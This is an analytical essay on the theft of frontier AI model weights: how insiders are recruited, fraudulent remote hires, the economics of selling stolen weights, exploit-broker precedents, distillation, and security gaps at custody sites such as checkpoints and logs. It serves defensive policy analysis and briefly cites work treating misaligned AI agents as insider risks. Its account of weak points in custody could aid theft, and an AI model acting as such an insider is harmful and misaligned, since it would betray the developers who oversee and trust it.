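RAND points out that recruiters can lie about who they are and what they want, so employees who would refuse a foreign spy may help one without knowing it. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND report's lead author described how a recruiter might fit a story to an employee's beliefs. The recruiter could tell someone who thinks AI should be free for everyone that the weights will go to a group working for that. Someone who wants more openness might believe they are helping a journalist, and someone who fears rapid progress might believe they are helping to slow it down.

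The insider and the recruiter can have entirely different motives. A theft that looks ideological may serve a state or criminal group that doesn't share the ideology. Many people in AI hold strong beliefs about openness and safety that recruiters could exploit, although there is no public case of anyone doing this to obtain weights.

Some hard evidence shows that insiders misjudge whom they are dealing with. In the defence study, 28 of the 83 offenders had contact with an undercover agent or someone else working for law enforcement. This supports RAND's claim about hidden identities better than its claim about hidden goals, since many of these offenders already intended to betray their employer.

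Recruiters can also choose their targets more carefully than before. INSA, a US intelligence and national security association, warned in 2025 that states increasingly use commercial, public and stolen data to target individuals. It said the Chinese Communist Party had collected personal, financial, medical and legal records from government and commercial databases. Such records could reveal who is in debt or has a secret, though INSA's warning doesn't show that anyone has used them against an AI company.

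In his interview, Nevo also gave a calculation to show why even trusted staff are a risk. Suppose that 50 people can read the weights and that each is 98% certain not to leak them. If their choices are independent:

chance that nobody leaks = 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

That leaves a chance of almost two in three that at least one of them leaks. The result depends heavily on the 98%, which reflects how sure an employer could feel about its staff and is not a measured rate of theft. At 99.9%, the chance of a leak falls to about 5%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, but the calculation shows how quickly small doubts about individuals add up across a group.

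### How RAND reached its view

RAND interviewed 32 people, only two of whom were specialists in insider threats. The others were 14 senior staff at leading AI companies (eight of them in security), six government national security staff who specialised in information security, six prominent figures in the security industry, and four independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI companies.

RAND asked the experts to rate how feasible each attack was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It then showed them provisional scores, invited objections and held workshops to discuss them in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or general remarks instead of single scores. RAND calls the published scores a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical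 average.

The scores estimate the chance that a single operation by the most capable attacker in a category would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several obstacles remain. A high score for bribery therefore wouldn't mean that a bribe would probably get the weights out of a well-guarded AI company.

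The experts disagreed far more about the human routes than about ordinary hacking. An average doesn't show this, because answers of 1 and 5 have the same average as two answers of 3. The experts could still agree that insiders are a major risk without agreeing on how the trouble would come about. But 22 of the 32 worked in some kind of security, so their agreement may partly reflect shared training and stories.

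Interviews like these are good for finding out which attacks informed people take seriously, especially when some of them know about cases that remain secret. RAND also looked for real examples of each attack, and it disregarded claims that an attack was infeasible when an example contradicted them. But a company can't use the interviews to estimate what share of its engineers would accept a bribe, or whether placed candidates outnumber extorted ones, and there is no series of known outcomes to check the scores against. Nevo acknowledged in his interview that human intelligence has a weaker academic community than cybersecurity and that it would be very hard to say how common candidate placement is.

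### How many insiders have a recruiter?

Studies of offenders suggest that most act on their own initiative. Jaros and colleagues counted 47 volunteers, who approached a recipient themselves, and 24 recruits. In Herbig's group from 1990 onwards, 60% volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited three-fifths of the others, and family or friends recruited the rest. Foreign services therefore recruited about 24% of the whole group, or roughly 16 of 67 people.

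Outside espionage, recruitment looks rarer still. The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University collects cases of insider fraud, sabotage, misuse and intellectual property theft. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) summarises about 1,100 offenders from this collection. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of them (14%), and competitors 29 (under 3%). At least 683 acted alone. The mix of offences limits the comparison, since someone who steals from an employer's accounts doesn't need a foreign government or a rival firm.

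All these figures probably understate recruitment, because they include only people who were caught. A volunteer has to find a recipient, often by contacting an embassy, and may end up talking to an undercover agent. An insider with a professional recruiter avoids that risk and can get advice on staying hidden. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't verify that, but it also suggests that the figures understate recruitment. The CERT figures also leave out cases that were dismissed or settled out of court. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that organisations should also treat AI agents with staff-like permissions as potential insider risks, but none of these studies cover such agents.

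Even allowing for this bias, a company that watches only for spies and rival firms will probably miss many potential thieves. An employee can decide to take the weights before looking for someone who wants them.

### Fraudulent remote hires

Jaros and colleagues found evidence that only nine of the 83 defence offenders had sought a particular job or career in order to steal. RAND describes candidate placement as costly and best suited to well-resourced groups. Remote work has made a cruder version much cheaper, because an applicant no longer has to appear in person or live in the right country.

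*AI Security Priorities*, a 2026 research agenda, identifies North Korea's use of deception to place workers in remote jobs as part of the insider threat. The practice is well documented outside AI. In 2024 KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff in security, hired a software engineer who had passed four video interviews and a background check but turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity. KnowBe4 noticed suspicious activity soon after the engineer's new work laptop was switched on, and said it had lost no data.

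KnowBe4 was one of many companies affected. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers pose as Americans. She kept company laptops at her home so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. According to the Justice Department, the scheme involved more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million.

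Most of these workers seem to want wages, which help fund the North Korean government, but some have also taken data. In January 2025 the FBI warned that North Korean workers had copied companies' code and held it for ransom once they were discovered. That June, US prosecutors described a scheme in which someone overseas had gained access to files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

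None of these cases involved the weights of a leading model, and a new remote programmer would not normally be allowed to read them. But the cases show that people with false identities have repeatedly passed the checks of ordinary companies, and an AI developer's suppliers are often ordinary companies. Small developers may be no better prepared. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, told Axios in 2024 that some of those he had advised "just haven't thought about it at all".

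### Warning signs and time to detection

In the defence study, Jaros and colleagues looked for ten kinds of warning sign and found at least one in 65 of the 83 cases. Twenty-one offenders had talked about what they were doing to someone who was neither an accomplice nor a handler. In 32 cases somebody noticed worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour, and in 23 of those somebody reported it. Twenty offenders had suffered a setback at work, such as a demotion or a refused request for leave, that contributed to their decision.

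The researchers learned much less from the offenders' backgrounds, finding no demographic pattern except that nearly all were men. Of the 57 whose citizenship history was known, 40 were American citizens by birth. Open resentment is also an unreliable sign. In the CERT cases, only 51 insiders (4.6%) showed signs of being disgruntled, and 34 of those committed sabotage.

The defence study has no comparison group of honest employees, so it can't be used to measure how well any of these signs distinguishes thieves from other staff. Suppose that one person in a company of 10,000 is planning a theft, and that colleagues notice something worrying about 39% of thieves (32 of 83) and 2% of everyone else. They would worry about roughly 200 innocent people and have a 39% chance of noticing the thief, so only about one in 500 of the people they worried about would be a thief. The 2% and the single thief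 are invented, but the same problem arises wherever theft is rare. A warning sign can justify a conversation, but it is very weak evidence of guilt.

Detection was often slow. According to the defence study's summary, most offenders were active for less than two years, but by the study's own count only 32 of 79 were active for two years or less. Eleven, including Montes, were active for more than ten years. These figures probably understate how long offenders in general stay active, because they leave out people who were never caught.

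The length of a spy's career may matter less for model weights than these figures suggest. A government spy usually keeps supplying new documents, and each delivery gives colleagues and investigators another chance to notice. Someone who takes a complete set of weights may only need to do it once. Catching that person within two years would be quick compared with the defence cases, but it would not recover the stolen copy.

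## Could stolen weights be sold?

Nobody has publicly documented a sale of stolen weights from a leading closed-weight model, and Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft that could have led to one. We can still work out who could use the weights and what might stop a sale, and compare the answers with existing illegal markets.

The closest public offer to a sale of stolen weights was for source code. A hacking group called TeamPCP stole about 450 code repositories from Mistral and advertised them on the dark web for no more than $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The group said the files were 5 gigabytes of internal code for training, fine-tuning and running models. Mistral confirmed the breach but said that its core repositories and research environments were unaffected. TeamPCP promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to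 be that buyer, and threatened to publish everything if nobody paid within a week. An asking price doesn't show that anyone would pay it, but $25,000 is very little for the internal code of a well-known AI developer, so either the files held few secrets or the sellers didn't expect rivals to compete for them.

### Four possible buyers

The weights are useless without computers to run them. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model would fill at least 25 chips (2,000 ÷ 80) and need extra memory to run. Data centres usually install these chips in groups of eight, which makes 32 a realistic minimum. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, running one copy would cost about $70,000 a month. Newer chips have more memory, and compression shrinks the file, so a buyer might need fewer chips. The buyer would also need engineers who can make the chips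 work together.

One running copy may be enough for a small team, but serving the public takes many more. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which developers stop enlarging their training runs and instead let models compute for much longer on each answer. In that future, a thief would avoid the cost of training but still pay for every answer. If the stolen model were used as widely as today's leading models, running it would cost much more than training it did.

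| Buyer | Possible use | Computers and skills | Main reason not to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Secret use for hacking or analysis | Often has both, or can call on national companies | May be able to steal the file itself |
| Rival developer | Study the model or build on it | Has both | Legal risk; cheaper ways to catch up |
| Criminal group | Fraud and hacking without filters or logs | Some skill; would have to rent or hijack the chips | Can download open-weight models for free |
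| Reseller of access | Sell the model's answers to customers | Needs the most chips, and staff to run a service | Easy to notice; rivals charge very little |

A state could benefit greatly from a secret copy because it doesn't need customers. Its analysts could use the model in-house, and its researchers could look for weaknesses that also affect the version the developer still offers. But a state may not need a seller. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which examines how the US government would respond to AI threats, includes a scenario in which a state steals the weights of a very powerful model. A government that can do that would buy from a freelance seller only if its own hackers and recruits had failed, or if buying was cheaper.

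A rival developer already has the chips and engineers, so its main risk in buying stolen weights is getting caught. With small models, that risk can be low. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a study of AI models inside mobile apps, found 60 cases in which several apps shared one model licence, and noted that under some licences the provider can hardly tell whether anyone has stolen the model. Some of those apps may have belonged to the same company, and the sums were small. A licence for software that locates facial features cost $10,000 for up to 10,000 activations. A developer couldn't easily detect a stolen frontier model running inside a rival's data centre either, but the rival would be risking its whole business and relying on many employees to keep quiet.

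Google's threat analysts have seen criminals and state-linked hackers break into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models there without paying for the computing power, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times story. This method suits models that fit on one or two servers. Hijacking 32 linked chips for weeks would be much harder to hide, because the victim would see the bill.

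Anyone selling access to a stolen model would have to compete with sellers who have almost no costs. According to LB.ua, Google's analysts found sellers offering illicit access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, and some promised a free replacement if the provider blocked the account. At 97% off, a $200 monthly subscription costs $6. Sellers of stolen accounts can charge so little because somebody else pays for the computing, but a reseller with stolen weights would have to rent the chips.

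There may not be many customers either. According to Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026), the security company Group-IB reported in January 2026 that at least three sellers of language models for criminal use had more than 1,000 customers between them, paying $30 to $200 a month. A thousand customers at the top price would bring in $200,000 a month. That would cover renting the hardware to run a few copies of a 2-terabyte model, with little left to pay the thief.

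### Proving that the file is genuine

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and that once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. Honest sellers get around this problem with patents and confidentiality agreements, but a thief can't enforce such an agreement in court.

Model weights are slightly easier to sell than most secrets, because the seller can let the buyer question the model without handing over the file. But good answers show only that the seller has access to a good model, which anyone with a paid account also has. To be certain that the weights are real, the buyer has to run the file on their own machines, and by then they already have it. So either the buyer pays before checking the file or the seller delivers it before being paid.

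Fear of fakes makes this worse. George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* used the example of used cars to explain how this kind of fear can ruin a market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers offer even less, until, in the extreme case, only bad cars remain.

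Buyers of criminal AI have already paid for a service that wasn't what its seller advertised. The security company Positive Technologies and the AI Talent Hub at Russia's ITMO University examined the leaked source code of WormGPT, which was sold as a special AI for hackers, and found that it ran on an ordinary open-weight model, Mistral-7B. The model had hidden instructions to pose as an AI without restrictions, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*, and it mostly retold public articles about cybersecurity. The advertised port scanning and self-changing viruses didn't exist. About 200 of the more than 4,000 registered users had paid.

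An analyst at the Russian security company Solar told Vedomosti that people who buy tools for cyberattacks are unlikely to ask the police to get their money back. The same applies to buyers of stolen weights. But WormGPT's customers were probably easier to fool than a state or an AI developer would be, since beginners are the main market for such services. An expert buyer could test a model on difficult problems and would quickly reject a 7-billion-parameter imitation. It would be harder to detect a strong model that is older or cheaper than the seller claims.

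Only the developer can check the file with confidence, by comparing it with the original. That makes the developer an obvious target for extortion, as in TeamPCP's invitation to Mistral. But the developer already has the weights, so it could buy only a promise to delete the copy, and it could not confirm that the thief had kept the promise.

### One copy, many sales

Somebody who sells a stolen file can keep a copy and sell it again, so buyers had only TeamPCP's word that it would keep its promise to sell to a single buyer. Buyers who understand this will offer less.

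Stolen weights are worth less to a buyer if others have them too, and how much less depends on what the buyer wants the model for. A state that uses it in secret loses little if another state has it, but a reseller loses nearly everything, because two resellers with the same model will undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of the chips. Every extra buyer might also publish the weights, and after that nobody would pay for them. Some copies may carry marks that let the developer trace them.

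Buyers and sellers who hope to trade again have a reason to behave honestly. An insider with one model to sell may never deal with the same buyer again, so neither side has much reason to keep its word. The insider also has to find a buyer, which has been a problem for sellers of stolen nuclear material too.

### A worked price

An example shows how these obstacles affect the price. All its numbers are invented. The most that a careful buyer would pay is:

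top price = *p* × *g* × *T* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the file is genuine, *g* is the buyer's monthly gain over using the best legal alternative, *T* is the number of months until the legal alternatives catch up, and *c* covers all running costs and expected penalties.

Suppose that *p* is 0.5, *g* is $10 million, *T* is 4 and *c* is $10 million. The top price is then 0.5 × $10 million × 4 − $10 million, or $10 million. If the alternatives catch up in two months instead of four, the expected gain only covers the costs and the top price is zero. Each month of delay lowers the top price by $5 million, so it also falls to zero if the thief takes two months to find a buyer.

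Doubt about whether the file is genuine has the same effect. A thief who risks prison might refuse to sell for less than $12 million, so no deal is possible at *p* = 0.5. If enough genuine sellers drop out for this reason, buyers will lower their estimate of *p*, as in Akerlof's used-car problem. At *p* = 0.25, with four months still to go, the top price is again zero.

The formula's simplifications could make the top price too high or too low. It keeps the monthly gain at $10 million until the alternatives catch up, whereas a real advantage would probably shrink gradually. If the monthly gain fell steadily to zero over the four months, the total gain would be $20 million instead of $40 million, and the top price would be zero. But the formula also includes every cost even if the file is fake. If $6 million of the costs arose only with a genuine file, the top price would rise to 0.5 × ($40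 million − $6 million) − $4 million, or $13 million.

A state might pay much more. It doesn't need to earn the money back, so its gain can include military or intelligence advantages that have no market price. It may already own the chips, and no foreign court can easily punish it, so its costs are lower. It may also have experts who can judge the file. For a state that wants to find weaknesses in the developer's own service, an equally capable open model is a poor substitute, so *T* can be longer too. If *p* is still 0.5, the monthly gain is $20 million, *T* is six months and costs are $4 million, the most the state would pay is $56 million.

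That is only the upper limit on the price. The seller is in a hurry, can't advertise and may know of only one interested government, so that government could pay little more than the least the seller would accept.

### Cheaper ways to get a similar model

*T* has the best evidence of the four numbers in the formula. According to Kommersant, Positive Technologies and ITMO estimate that open-weight models match closed ones on cyber tasks after 5 to 13 months. This fits Bengio and colleagues' more general estimate that the best open models were less than a year behind. With the other invented values unchanged, the top price is $15 million at 5 months and $55 million at 13 months. Both prices are probably too high for a model that is already on the market, because the theft, the sale and the buyer's preparations all take up part of that time. A thief who took the model before its release would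 have longer.

The money a rival saves by buying stolen weights instead of training its own model also shrinks quickly. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about fourfold each year because of better methods and chips.

For some tasks the monthly gain may already be zero. CBS News reports that Moonshot claims its open-weight Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Moonshot was assessing its own model, but anyone can download Kimi K3 and check.

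Criminals seem to have noticed that open-weight models are an alternative to stolen ones. The security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and saw mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rise sharply, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). Forum members ranked the models by how readily they comply with requests, and some removed the safety training themselves. Forum posts are only a rough guide to what people do, but a group skilled enough to run stolen weights can also run an open model, and nobody will prosecute it just for downloading one.

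The best open models are a weaker substitute for stolen weights when a developer has kept its most dangerous model from the public. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* describes Anthropic's Mythos as a leading cybersecurity model that only members of its Project Glasswing programme can use. A hacker can't get a similar model with an ordinary subscription, so stolen weights of such a model would sell for more than those of a model anyone can subscribe to.

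Rival developers can also use distillation as a substitute for stolen weights. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the firms have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, through bulk subscriptions and a grey market of "transfer stations", intermediaries that hide where requests come from. The agencies believe distillation made the firms' development much faster and cheaper.

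A rough calculation suggests why. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens of answers would cost $250,000, a fortieth of the $10 million in the worked example. The buyer of those answers also doesn't have to wonder whether a stolen file is genuine. It must still train its own model, though, and nobody outside the companies knows the full cost of that. DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.6 million, but the agencies say this leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

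The agencies also claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable to train Kimi K3, Engadget reports. If so, the two substitutes are connected, because distillation helps produce the open models that everyone else can download. Distillation also happens outside China. According to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output.

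Distillation still gives a developer less than the weights would. A White House memo of April 2026 said that the resulting models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). They may be weaker than they appear, because a student model learns only what its questions happen to bring out, and the provider can make the answers less useful for training. The agencies advise providers to vary their answers, limit how much reasoning they reveal and quietly send suspected distillers to weaker models. If these defences work, companies that can no longer copy a model through its answers could have more reason to want the weights.

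### Peter Williams and the exploit brokers

The best-documented comparable trade is in exploits, pieces of code that use a software flaw to break into a device. The most valuable are "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Governments buy them for spying, often through brokers who advertise openly.

Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, became general manager of Trenchant, a part of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant sells hacking tools only to the US government and selected allies. From April 2022 to August 2025, Williams used his access to steal at least eight exploit components, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He sold them to a Russian broker under contracts worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency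 and received $1.3 million.

The Justice Department did not name the broker, but the Treasury identified it as Operation Zero when it sanctioned the company and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. Operation Zero has offered up to $20 million for tools that break into iPhones and Android phones, and says it sells only to customers outside NATO countries, according to The Hacker News' *Defense Contractor Employee Jailed for Selling 8 Zero-Days to Russian Broker* (2026).

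*Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (Zetter Zero Day, 2025) reports payment terms from a court document that dealt with several obstacles a seller of weights would face. Williams used a false name and signed a separate contract for each tool. The broker paid the first instalment only after confirming that the code worked, and promised more if the code kept working. The broker also agreed to pay $10,000 a month for at least three months of support. The first contract was for about $240,000. A December 2023 contract was for $2 million, in line with a price the broker had advertised, and a June 2025 contract promised $300,000 at once and two later payments of $100,000.

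This arrangement protected the broker better than it protected Williams. He had to hand over the code first and trust the broker to pay, and he collected about a third of the maximum. Some payments weren't due until after investigators caught him, so the shortfall doesn't show that the broker cheated. The broker also had a good reason to keep paying, since Williams kept bringing new tools. A thief with a single set of weights couldn't count on that incentive.

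Williams had no control over what happened to the tools after he sold them. He recognised that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russian broker, but he still sold at least one more tool. The Treasury says that Operation Zero resold his tools to at least one unauthorised user. Other exploits have spread further. Google traced one collection of iPhone exploits from a customer of a surveillance company to a suspected Russian espionage group and then to criminals operating from China. Google couldn't establish how the collection changed hands, but saw signs of an active "second hand" market.

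In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release. He also had to pay $1.3 million in restitution and forfeit the same amount. In May the court ordered him to pay his former employers another $10 million, while prosecutors had wanted $35 million, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. The $35 million figure came from Williams, who told the FBI he thought two of the eight tools were worth about that much, so it is a weak measure of the damage. Even the $10 million is several times what Williams received.

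The case also weakens the argument that well-paid staff are too expensive to bribe. Williams earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the years he was stealing from it. Prosecutors said he wanted a better lifestyle, and his lawyer and family said he was depressed and had money troubles. His seniority did not make the company safer either. When Trenchant learned in October 2024 that some of its code had reached a foreign broker, it put him in charge of the internal investigation and fired one of his subordinates. He kept selling after the FBI interviewed him.

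Williams's trade depended on conditions that don't exist for model weights. Governments have bought exploits for years, so brokers know roughly what to charge and who might pay, but no broker is known to publish prices for stolen weights. A buyer can test an exploit on an ordinary phone, while testing weights takes a rack of expensive chips. Exploits stop working when the software's maker fixes the flaw, which is why the broker paid for support. Stolen weights keep working, but better models overtake them, and the thief can't update them.

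Independent researchers also find flaws and sell them legally, so a broker may not know whether an exploit was stolen. It isn't clear whether the Russian broker knew that Williams was stealing from his employer. But a broker offered the weights of a leading closed model would know they were stolen, because only the developer and its chosen custodians hold them lawfully.

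## What makes a site that holds weights easy to steal from?

A thief needs only one copy of the weights. RAND warns that an organisation can protect its main systems thoroughly and still lose the weights if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. Outside custodians hold many of those other copies. The Mistral leak came from an employee of one such custodian, a customer.

### Who controls each site

How easily an insider can take the weights depends largely on who can enter the building, who administers the machines, who supervises the staff and who keeps the logs. An organisation that controls all four can at least see the whole problem, but most custody arrangements divide them among several parties. The table shows typical arrangements, though contracts vary.

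| Custodian | Building | Machines | Staff near the weights | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own clusters and offices | Developer, sometimes with a landlord | Developer | Developer's engineers and maintenance firms | Developer |
| Cloud host | Host or its landlord | Host | Host's technicians and the developer's engineers | Mostly the host |
| Customer running the model itself | Customer | Customer | Customer's administrators | Customer |
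| Outside tester or contractor with a copy | Tester or contractor | Tester or contractor, or its cloud host | Its own staff | Tester or contractor |
| Model repository | Repository's cloud host | Repository and its host | Repository's engineers and anyone the account holder lets in | Repository; the account holder sees some of them |
| Data centre abroad | Often a local owner | Developer, cloud host or local partner | Largely local | Operator, under local law |

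Even a developer that owns its data centre has two places to guard, because the weights are stored beside the chips while the engineers work in offices elsewhere. The speaker in *Security* thought it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to the desert to work next to the machines. The engineers reach the weights over a network, so a thief can use a badly protected laptop in San Francisco to get at weights in a guarded building in Texas. Outside firms also send people into the data centre to repair the cooling and replace failed parts.

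A cloud host may keep logs that the developer can't read. Amazon rents out other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to its documentation, Amazon copies each model into accounts run by its own staff, and the developer can't access those accounts or their logs. This protects customers' privacy by preventing the developer from reading their requests, but it also means that the developer would have to rely on the host to notice if one of its technicians copied the weights.

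In 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese state used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it years before the theft. The State Department discovered the intrusion through detailed logs that it had paid extra for and that customers on cheaper plans didn't have. Still, a large host such as Microsoft has more security staff than a young AI company and a reputation to protect, so moving the weights to one may well reduce the overall risk.

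Customers who run a closed model themselves control everything in the table. Google has offered its Gemini models for customers' own data centres since 2025, and in January of that year OpenAI announced that it would install one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory. Los Alamos may protect the weights better than OpenAI does, but other customers will protect them less well.

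Outside testers and contractors usually use a model through an interface, so they don't hold its weights. But some kinds of research require access to the model's internal workings, and the developer must then either let the researchers work where the weights are already stored or send them a copy. If it sends a copy, a group with a dozen employees and no security team may have to protect the same file as a company with thousands of employees.

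Model repositories such as Hugging Face hold private files as well as public ones. The account holder decides who can read a private model, and mistakes are easy to make. In one demonstration, a security researcher controlled an unverified Hugging Face account under a company's name. Employees who thought the account was real uploaded private models to it, and the researcher could read all of them. The employees had permission to use the files and didn't intend to leak them, but the check on who owned the account failed.

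When a data centre is abroad, the host government can also reach the building. RAND cautions that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power to run operations on their own soil. The same reasoning applies to a foreign company's building there, since the host government can order a search, pressure local staff or demand the logs. Control of a site can also be split among several companies. According to the 2025 announcement of Stargate UAE, a large AI site in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

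In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Operators publish little about the security of particular foreign sites, so outsiders can't compare them with American ones. A site's distance from the developer is a poor guide to its security, because a well-run site in an allied country may be safer than a neglected server at headquarters.

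### Extra copies and poor inventories

Training routinely produces extra copies of the weights. A long run saves its state at regular intervals so that it can resume after a fault, and each save, called a checkpoint, includes a portable copy of the weights at that moment. A run that saved every six hours for 90 days would write 360 checkpoints. Engineers delete most of them, but one left over from the last week may be worth nearly as much to an expert thief as the finished model. It also predates the post-training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), which compares widely used standards with the needs of AI training, finds that those standards don't adequately cover access to checkpoints.

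Staff make extra copies of the weights for good reasons and then forget them. These may include backups, compressed versions for testing, and a file that somebody moved to another server during an urgent repair. Each copy falls under the access rules of the place where it is stored, which may be much looser than those of the main store.

A custodian can't guard copies it doesn't know about, so it needs an inventory. Errors in that inventory can also cause false alarms. In July 2004 Los Alamos stopped nearly all its work because two disks of classified data seemed to be missing. About six months later, investigators concluded that the disks had never existed and that staff had only recorded bar codes for them.

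An accurate inventory of weights would show which copies need guarding and which ones nobody needs any more. But it wouldn't reveal a theft the way an inventory of disks can, because someone who copies a file leaves the original in place.

### Permissions, leavers and storage devices

Broad permissions build up because people complain when they lack access but rarely when they have too much. An engineer who gets permission to read the weights for one project keeps it after moving to another. Giving a whole team access is the easiest way to avoid delays during a busy launch, and few managers revoke it afterwards.

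Shared accounts make this worse. If ten technicians use one administrator account, the log shows that the account copied a file but not who was using it, so any of them can deny copying it. Somebody also has to change the password whenever one of the ten leaves, and people often put that off.

Access that outlasts a person's employment has caused large losses of other data. In April 2022 the payments company Block disclosed that a former employee had downloaded customer reports the previous December, after leaving the company. Block contacted about 8.2 million current and former customers. The person had needed the reports for an earlier job, so granting access was reasonable, and the failure was not removing it when they left. Removing access can take longer when a vendor holds the weights, because the developer may not know that a vendor's technician has resigned until the vendor mentions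 it.

The size of the weights gives less protection against someone inside the building. Sending a 2-terabyte file over the internet would attract attention, but the file fits on a drive the size of a bank card, and limits on outbound network traffic don't stop someone from carrying that drive out. RAND includes routine searches for unauthorised devices among its SL3 measures, and notes that a USB cable costing $180 can give someone full remote control of a computer. Failed and retired drives need the same scrutiny, since a technician who takes one away for disposal may be carrying part of the model.

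### Logs, alarms and vendors' standards

Good logs are harder to keep in a training cluster than in an office. Companies traditionally inspect data where it enters or leaves the building, but most training traffic runs between machines inside the cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the monitoring methods used in ordinary company networks may be infeasible for this much traffic. If an insider moved the weights from a guarded machine to a less guarded one in the same cluster, the transfer might look like ordinary training traffic.

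Pausing training to investigate also costs money. At the $3 per chip per hour assumed earlier, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $300,000 an hour, or $7.2 million a day. A manager who pauses training for a false alarm will have to explain that bill, but may never hear about a real theft they ignored. Staff therefore have a strong reason to assume that an odd log entry is harmless.

Vendors often have to meet a lower standard than the developer. RAND asks only for a review of suppliers' security at SL2, but at SL3 it wants their security to match the organisation's own. In practice, the security rules in data centres typically come from what users have demanded in their contracts, not from an agreed set of best practices, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the American company Gladstone AI. A customer who wants cheap capacity quickly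 may demand little security.

Security certificates don't guarantee that a site protects its weights either. The Foundation for American Innovation compared common standards, including those of the US standards institute NIST, with the design of training clusters and concluded that none had been written with AI training in mind. The standards are still useful for the ordinary parts of a data centre, but a site can honestly pass an audit while its checkpoints are exposed, because the auditor has no reason to ask about them.

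### How risk adds up across sites

A calculation shows why weak sites deserve more attention than they usually get. Suppose that a developer keeps weights at one strong site, with a 1% chance of a leak each year, and at five weak ones, with a 5% chance each. These rates are invented. If the sites are independent, nothing leaks only if every one of them holds, so:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 23.4%

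The chance of at least one leak is the right measure of theft risk for weights, because a thief who gets the file from one site gains nothing by taking it from another.

| Change | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 23.4% |
| Make the strong site perfect | 22.6% |
| Remove three of the weak sites | 10.7% |
| Bring all five weak sites up to the strong site's standard | 5.9% |

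Perfecting security at the strong site would probably cost the most and barely reduce the risk. Removing three weak sites cuts the risk by more than half and may save money. The difference grows with time. Over five years, the chance of at least one leak is about 74% with all six sites and 43% with three.

Improving the weak sites works even better in this example, but it may be impractical. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes purpose-built sites that could protect weights while a model answers requests. Their limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use, and RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Closing sites will often be easier for a commercial developer.

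The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. Sites may share a maintenance contractor, login system or software, so one corrupt technician or one flaw could expose several at once. The true risk could be higher or lower than 23.4%, depending on what the 5% figures already include.

Suppose the chance of theft from at least one site is 23.4% a year, leaving out any danger the sites share. If there is also a 3% chance each year that somebody abuses a common administration tool to reach every site, the total rises to 1 − 0.97 × 0.766, or about 25.7%. Removing three weak sites lowers it to 13.3%, but closing more sites cannot bring it below 3% while the tool remains in use.

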